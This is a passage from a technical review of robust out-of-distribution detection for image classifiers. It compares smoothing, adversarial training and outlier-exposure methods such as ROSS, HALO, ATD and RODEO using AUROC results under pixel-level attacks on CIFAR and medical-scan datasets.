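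PRO helps much more against the in-distribution attack than against the outlier attack. It never raises a score, so it cannot restore the score of an in-distribution image that an attacker has lowered. Its AUROC under this attack probably improves because the attacked image's score is already close to a local minimum, so PRO lowers it less than it lowers the scores of clean outliers. An outlier attack at 8/255 can change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels, and PRO's steps are too small to undo this. On CIFAR-100, PRO makes the outlier attack slightly more damaging.

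ROSS does about equally well in both directions. Its largest lead over PRO is 0.44, with GEN as the base score, under the outlier attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. But at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, ROSS performs below chance with every base score.

The noise level decides how much clean detection ROSS loses. These are its AUROCs with GEN on CIFAR-10, with both attacks at 8/255:

| Standard deviation of noise | Clean | In-distribution attack | Outlier attack |
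|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

At a noise level of 0.25, the attacks do little further damage because the noise has already destroyed most of the signal. At the chosen level of 0.1, ROSS has a clean AUROC of 0.847, while Chen and colleagues measured 0.903 for plain GEN on the same kind of backbone. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures are 0.698 and 0.802. On ImageNet, there is almost no loss in clean AUROC, but Stoica and colleagues ran no attacks there.

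### How far to trust the attacks

RobustBench excludes networks that have random outputs or run an optimisation loop at test time, because standard attacks often fail on them even when they are not robust. ROSS has random outputs, and PRO runs such a loop. The attacks in the table followed the gradient of the base score at the image itself and did not account for what PRO or ROSS does afterwards.

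This matters for ROSS because, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, its noise of 0.1 typically moves a pixel by about 25 brightness levels, three times as far as the attack can. A perturbation that works on the original image may work less well on the noisy copies. Stoica and colleagues therefore also attacked ROSS directly, by averaging gradients over random noise. At 4/255 with five noisy copies, this attack was weaker than the simple one, leaving AUROC about 0.03 higher. They argue that the simple attack is stronger because its gradients are more precise. That may be so, but the direct attack did not find the worst case, because the simple attack's perturbation did more damage and could have been used as a starting point. Averaging over many more copies would be a better test.

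Smoothing can also give a guarantee that holds against every attack. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, proved one for the median when they introduced median smoothing to protect the bounding boxes of object detectors. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length below $r$, the median after the attack stays between two percentiles of the scores before it:

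$$\Phi(-r/\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(r/\sigma)$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and $r=0.1$, the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles. But on a CIFAR image, a perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by only about half a brightness level. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. At that length the lower percentile is about $10^{-67}$, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Stoica and colleagues claim only empirical robustness for ROSS.

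### Smoothing instead of a robust backbone, or on top of one

ROSS is easy to compare with the TRADES backbone that Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored with GEN, because both experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 40 attack steps at 8/255, and outliers from the same six sources.

| Detector | Clean | In-distribution attack | Outlier attack | Double attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backbone, ROSS with GEN | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.54 | not tested |
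| TRADES backbone, GEN | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Smoothing an ordinary network gives similar AUROCs under single attacks and much better clean detection. It also needs no retraining, and running the 25 copies in parallel raised the time per image only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. ROSS looks like the better choice for an operator who already has an ordinary classifier and expects weak attacks.

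TRADES would probably do better than ROSS under a double attack. Adding the two shifts gives an AUROC of about 0.23 for ROSS, using the same linear model that predicted the 2022 results well. Neither attack on TRADES used the exact gradient of GEN, but the mismatch is probably larger for ROSS, so its single-attack results may be more inflated. ROSS also doesn't protect the classifier's labels, so an attacker can still change the predicted label of an accepted image from cat to dog. A robust backbone makes this harder.

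Nobody has shown whether combining these scores with adversarial training gives more robustness than either alone. Stoica and colleagues promise results on robust networks in their introduction, but all the backbones in their experiments had standard training. They concede that adversarially trained defences may be better against stronger attacks.

ROSS would not help if the score were perfectly linear. The noise would shift the score up as often as down, so the median over many copies would equal the original score, and the instability would be the same for every image. Smoothing helps when the score has steep slopes that change direction within the range of the noise. Adversarial training may already remove many such slopes, leaving less for ROSS to smooth, since halving the attack budget roughly halved the shift on HAT, as it would for a linear score. But if the backbone tolerates noise,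 adding it might reduce detection performance on clean inputs less, so the operator could use more.

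## What training on outliers adds

Adversarial training on in-distribution images limits how far an attacker can move a detection score, but it leaves the scores of in-distribution images and outliers close together even without an attack. In the best-controlled comparisons on CIFAR-10, also training on outliers roughly doubles the gap between the two groups' scores but doesn't further limit how far an attacker can move them.

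### The training objectives

Outlier exposure adds one term to ordinary training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\big[\text{CE}(p(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{oe}}}\big[\text{KL}(p(x')\,\|\,\mathcal U)\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{oe}}$ is a collection of sample outliers and $\mathcal U$ is the uniform distribution over the known classes. Neither term involves an attack. The second term is smallest when the network assigns equal probability to every known class on each sample outlier. Minimizing it is meant to make the network do the same on outliers it has never seen.

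ALOE puts an attack inside both terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\text{CE}(p(x+\delta),y)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{oe}}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\text{CE}(p(x'+\delta),\mathcal U)\Big]$$

The attack searches for the perturbation of a sample outlier that moves the output farthest from uniform, and training then makes the output at that point more uniform. Chen and colleagues also tested an intermediate version called AOE, which attacks the in-distribution images but not the sample outliers.

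ATOM, from the same group, gives the network an extra class for outliers and uses the probability of that class as the detection score. During training, it searches a large outlier collection for images the network does not yet recognise as outliers, and attacks some of them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that it never attacks the in-distribution images.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues built ATD on a frozen HAT classifier. They removed its last layer and passed the remaining features $h(x)$ to a discriminator $\mathcal D$, which estimates the probability that an image is in-distribution. The discriminator maximises

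$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\log\min_{\delta}\mathcal D(h(x+\delta))\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{oe}}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\delta}\mathcal D(h(x'+\delta))\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log\big(1-\mathcal D(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into artificial features and is trained to make the discriminator accept them. The real outliers are photographs of dishes from Food-101, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Training attacks both the in-distribution images and the real outliers, but not the generated features, because $G$ is already trained to fool the discriminator and attacking its output could destabilise training.

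### Clean outliers and attacked outliers

Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments come close to separating the effects of the two kinds of training, but only at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The detection score is MSP, and the last two columns show the AUROCs converted into standard deviations of the score difference, as in the earlier sections.

| Training | Clean AUROC | Double attack | Clean gap | Combined shift |
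|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.916 | 0.103 | 1.38 | 2.64 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 | 2.18 | 2.85 |
| Adversarial, in-distribution only | 0.872 | 0.667 | 1.14 | 0.70 |
| AOE (clean outliers) | 0.978 | 0.784 | 2.01 | 1.22 |
| ALOE (attacked outliers) | 0.983 | 0.913 | 2.13 | 0.77 |

Outlier exposure alone widens the gap, but an attacker can still move the scores as far as without it. Adversarial training alone reduces the shift by almost three quarters and narrows the gap a little. AOE keeps most of the wider gap, but its scores move farther under attack than with adversarial training alone. ALOE also attacks the outliers during training, which removes nearly all of that extra movement. The combined shift on CIFAR-100 follows the same pattern, at 0.80 for adversarial training alone, 0.92 for AOE and 0.70 for ALOE. Small differences between these shifts mean little because the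 conversion assumes Gaussian scores, a crude approximation for MSP after outlier exposure.

At 8/255 the benefit is smaller and depends on the score. Using MSP on CIFAR-10, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.442 for standard adversarial training, 0.527 for AOE and 0.538 for ALOE under the outlier attack. HAT, which uses no outliers, reached 0.548. With Mahalanobis distance, ALOE did worse than standard adversarial training under the double attack, 0.132 against 0.232. One likely reason is that ALOE's outlier term acts on the class probabilities and does not directly separate the features used to compute that distance. As with AT and HAT, the training recipes may differ in more than the outliers.

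### HALO and its matched pairs

HALO provides a closer comparison. It keeps the HAT loss for in-distribution images and adds an outlier loss modelled on TRADES:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{oe}}}\Big[\text{KL}(p(x')\,\|\,\mathcal U)+\beta\max_{\delta}\text{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x'+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first part of the outlier loss flattens the output on a clean outlier, and the second keeps the output stable under attack. Removing the whole outlier loss leaves HAT. Removing only HAT's helper term leaves TRADES with outliers, the extended loss from the comparison with ALOE. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore have two pairs of networks, and the networks within each pair differ in outlier training but share their other loss weights. They trained each network three times on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 40 PGD steps at 8/255. They computed AUROCs with GEN as the score and averaged them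 over six outlier datasets.

| Training | Clean | In-distribution attack | Outlier attack | Double attack | Clean gap | Combined shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.719 | 0.576 | 0.608 | 0.463 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| TRADES with outliers | 0.902 | 0.757 | 0.779 | 0.588 | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| HAT | 0.763 | 0.582 | 0.626 | 0.437 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| HALO | 0.920 | 0.776 | 0.802 | 0.604 | 1.41 | 1.14 |

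In both pairs, training on outliers roughly doubles the gap. The attacker's combined shift also grows, by 59% for TRADES and 31% for HAT, but the gap grows more, which lifts the double-attack AUROC above chance. The improvement under attack therefore comes from better separation on clean images.

The backbone's share of the robustness depends on the baseline. Under the outlier attack, HAT's AUROC is 0.126 above chance (0.5) and HALO's is 0.302 above it, so robust training without outliers supplies about 42% of HALO's advantage over chance. The figure for TRADES is 39%. Under the in-distribution attack the share is 30% in both pairs, and under the double attack it is zero, because neither TRADES nor HAT reaches chance. But a network trained with outlier exposure and no adversarial training has an average AUROC of only 0.01 under the outlier attack. Measured from 0.01 instead of chance, TRADES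 supplies 78% of the improvement that TRADES with outliers achieves. Chance is the more useful baseline for an operator, who gains nothing from a detector that improves from 0.01 to 0.4.

Adding outliers to TRADES barely changed classification accuracy under attack and raised clean accuracy from 80.6% to 83.4%. There is also no sign that HALO's gains come from gradients that make PGD less effective. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, perturbing them with PGD reduced HALO's AUROC to 0.679, compared with 0.784 under a gradient-free attack.

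Lyons Keenan and colleagues also applied HAT's helper idea to the sample outliers, limiting how far stability extends around them, and the double-attack AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.511. They suspect that the sample outliers resemble test outliers less than in-distribution training photographs resemble in-distribution test photographs, so stability has to extend farther around the sample outliers to be useful.

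On CIFAR-100 the gains are small. Adding outliers to HAT raises the clean AUROC from 0.697 to 0.772 and the AUROC under single attacks from 0.47 and 0.48 to 0.52, but the AUROC under the double attack stays at about 0.30. The gains are large on German traffic signs, where HALO has an AUROC of 0.943 under the double attack, compared with 0.595 for TRADES without outliers.

### Taking ATD apart

ATD's ablation on CIFAR-10 seems to measure directly what robust features contribute. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe each variant as changing only one thing, so they presumably still trained the discriminator on attacked images in the variant with ordinary features. The last row is HAT's best post-hoc score.

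| Detector | Clean | In-distribution attack | Outlier attack | Double attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD with ordinary features | 0.706 | 0.263 | 0.147 | 0.029 |
| ATD with HAT features, no attacks in discriminator training | 0.947 | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.511 |
| ATD on raw images | 0.923 | 0.789 | 0.771 | 0.560 |
| ATD on raw images, generated images also attacked | 0.916 | 0.776 | 0.758 | 0.546 |
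| Full ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |
| HAT with OpenMax, no outliers | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |

In the outlier-attack column, replacing ordinary features with HAT features raises the AUROC from 0.147 to 0.720, and also attacking images during the discriminator's training raises it to 0.862. For several reasons, it would be wrong to conclude from these figures that the features supply 80% of the total gain.

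The detector with ordinary features is an unrepresentative baseline because it is poor even before an attack, with a clean AUROC of 0.706. OpenGAN, which ATD builds on, also runs a discriminator on ordinary features, and it reached 0.971 on clean images and 0.425 under the outlier attack. Using 0.425 as the baseline would reduce the features' share to 68%. However, OpenGAN's results are not a good baseline either, because its evaluation lets information leak between the images in a batch.

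Robust features and attacks during discriminator training can also partly replace each other, so the gain credited to each depends on which is added first. The discriminator that works on raw images has no robust backbone, yet it does better under attack than the one trained on HAT features without attacks.

The detector that scored 0.720 was trained on outliers, both photographs of food and generated features. HAT without any outliers reached 0.648. Measured from chance, that is 41% of full ATD's advantage, close to the share in the HALO pairs. This comparison is much looser, though, because ATD uses a discriminator where HAT uses OpenMax, and ATD was attacked with 100 steps and HAT with ten. Lyons Keenan and colleagues add that the published ATD took its features from a network trained on extra images with machine-made labels. If the HAT baseline lacked those images, part of ATD's lead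 comes from additional in-distribution data.

For these reasons, the AUROCs can't be split cleanly into separate contributions, but the shifts agree with the HALO results. The in-distribution and outlier attacks shift full ATD's scores by 0.60 and 0.49 standard deviations, and those of HAT with OpenMax by 0.63 and 0.54. Without attacks, the gap between in-distribution and outlier scores is 1.58 for ATD and 0.92 for HAT with OpenMax. ATD is therefore about as stable as its backbone's post-hoc score and separates the images much better. When the discriminator is trained without attacks, the two shifts rise to 0.97 and 1.03, so a new head trained on clean images can lose some of the stability of the features it uses.

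### Generating outlier images

A fixed outlier collection may look nothing like the outliers a detector receives in use. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) instead generates outliers to suit the in-distribution data. It starts from the names of the known classes and finds related words, such as "nail" for "screw", dropping those too close in meaning to a known class. It also adds descriptions of damage, such as "a broken screw". It then adds some noise to a real in-distribution image and removes it with a diffusion model, using CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to steer the result towards the new description. A filter discards images that still match the original label too well. The method then adversarially trains a classifier with an extra outlier class on the real and generated images.

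These are the average AUROCs over eight outlier datasets, with the double attack at 8/255:

| Detector | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: double | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no outliers | 0.805 | 0.199 | 0.700 | 0.119 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.278 | 0.793 | 0.247 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.684 | 0.877 | 0.536 |
| RODEO | 0.954 | 0.735 | 0.914 | 0.691 |

RODEO's published averages, 0.695 and 0.647 under attack, are lower because they also include the other CIFAR dataset, which is a harder test. With CIFAR-10 in-distribution and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, RODEO scores 0.378 under attack, and adversarial training without outliers scores 0.151. Generated outliers give no protection without adversarial training. When RODEO is trained that way, its AUROC on the same pair falls from 0.830 on clean inputs to 0.000 under attack.

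Mirzaei and colleagues' baseline figures look like adjusted versions of results that Azizmalayeri and colleagues published in 2022, so they should not count as independent measurements. On CIFAR-10, the AUROCs under attack for standard adversarial training, OSAD and OpenGAN are each exactly 0.009 below the 2022 values on all nine outlier datasets. On CIFAR-100, the averages for standard adversarial training, OSAD, ALOE and ATD are all 0.017 lower. Mirzaei and colleagues write that they attacked every detector with 1,000 steps, but new attacks would be unlikely to produce such constant differences. The comparison with adversarial training is also uneven, because their method uses a different score and adds knowledge from an image generator trained on 67 million examples.

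### Which outliers help

Mirzaei and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the outliers used to train their detector. In this test, a single class or a single type of medical scan is in-distribution. The figures are AUROCs under the double attack, at 8/255 for the first three datasets and 2/255 for the scans.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | Head CT | Covid-19 X-rays |
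|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.152 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.693 | 0.645 | 0.428 | 0.013 | 0.234 |
| Dream-OOD (another image generator) | 0.247 | 0.207 | 0.514 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| RODEO | 0.702 | 0.613 | 0.946 | 0.686 | 0.583 |

As training outliers for CIFAR, ImageNet photographs work about as well as RODEO's generated images and much better than Dream-OOD's. They are practically useless for head scans, because a network can tell a head scan from a photograph without learning anything about unusual head scans.

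Mirzaei and colleagues support the preference for nearby outliers with a theorem. In their model, in-distribution data follow a standard Gaussian around zero, test outliers a Gaussian around $a$, and training outliers a Gaussian around $a'$. The best classifier for the training data scores an input by its position along $a'$ and puts the threshold halfway between zero and $a'$, at $\|a'\|/2$. Suppose $a$ has length 3 and the attacker can move any input by 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm. If the training outliers are also centered at distance 3 in the same direction, the detector misclassifies 16% of in-distribution inputs and 16% of test outliers under attack. If they are centered at distance 5 instead, the threshold moves out to 2.5 and the detector misses half of the test outliers under attack.

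But this result concerns the threshold, and the experiments measure AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Moving $a'$ farther out in the same direction leaves the ranking of scores unchanged, so the AUROC under the double attack stays at 0.92. If $a'$ instead points 60 degrees away from $a$, the AUROC falls to 0.64 at any distance. The model therefore supports using varied outliers more than it supports using nearby ones. Real outliers near the data may help because they make the network learn finer distinctions, which a model with fixed Gaussian features cannot represent.

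### Outliers in feature space

AROS, Mirzaei and Mathis's detector, trains on artificial outlier features instead of outlier images. It first trains a classifier adversarially on in-distribution images and fits a Gaussian to each class's features. It then samples features where the fitted density is below a small threshold, such as 0.001, and labels them as outliers. The final detector learns to separate these artificial features from the real ones. It passes both through a neural differential equation, a layer that changes them over continuous time. Training encourages in-distribution and outlier features to settle at different stable points, so that the features of a slightly perturbed input still settle where they would have without the attack. A last layer with orthogonal weights pushes the two sets of stable points apart.

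With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, AROS has an AUROC of 0.801 under the double attack, compared with at most 0.278 for post-hoc scores on an adversarially trained classifier. With the two datasets swapped, AROS has an AUROC of 0.670. If these results hold up, a robust backbone can support strong detection without real outliers, provided that the detector is trained to learn the boundary of the known data.

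It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the artificial outliers, because the stabilising layer and the orthogonal layer are also new. The density threshold is also a strange way to find the edge of the data. A Gaussian with eight or more independent features of unit variance has a density below 0.001 even at its centre. A network has hundreds of features, so depending on their scale, the rule may accept nearly every sample as an outlier, including typical ones. Mirzaei and Mathis found that performance changed little with the threshold, which is reassuring for users but also suggests that the threshold may not work as intended.

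### The case against outlier training

ATOM's training protects against perturbed outliers but not perturbed in-distribution images. On CIFAR-10, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured a clean AUROC of 0.983 for ATOM, better than any robust detector in their study, but only 0.156 when the attacker perturbed in-distribution images. HAT with OpenMax, which was trained without outliers, scored 0.613 under the same attack. An attacker can easily make ATOM assign a perturbed horse image to its extra class for outliers, because nothing in its training prevents this.

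ATOM's protection is unreliable even against outlier attacks. On CIFAR-100, Azizmalayeri and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.728 under the outlier attack, while Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured an AUROC of practically zero on all five of their outlier datasets. The latter group's ATOM network was also much weaker on clean images, so at least part of the disagreement comes from differences in training.

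A detector may also learn to recognise its training outliers instead of unfamiliar images in general. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the TIN597 photographs for outlier exposure, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data. The clean AUROC was 0.9998 on TinyImageNet but only 0.736 on CIFAR-10. The TIN597 and TinyImageNet photographs do not overlap, but they probably share traces of similar processing. In the 2022 experiments with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, ALOE's clean AUROC was above 0.98 on LSUN and iSUN but no higher than 0.851 on any other outlier dataset. Testing such a detector only on the outliers it handles well would badly overestimate its performance.

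Someone also has to collect the outliers and remove any that show a known class, because those would train the classifier to lower its confidence in correct answers. Attacking the outliers during training adds computation. HALO's batches contain as many outliers as in-distribution images, which roughly doubles the number of images to attack at each step. Azizmalayeri and colleagues needed about nine hours on one consumer graphics card to train the robust feature extractor and another five to train ATD on top of it. RODEO took about an hour to generate 10,000 small images and 16 hours to train. The extra work is modest for CIFAR, where suitable photographs are easy to find. It matters more for medical scans, where general photographs hardly help and an operator would need a generator that can produce convincing abnormal scans.
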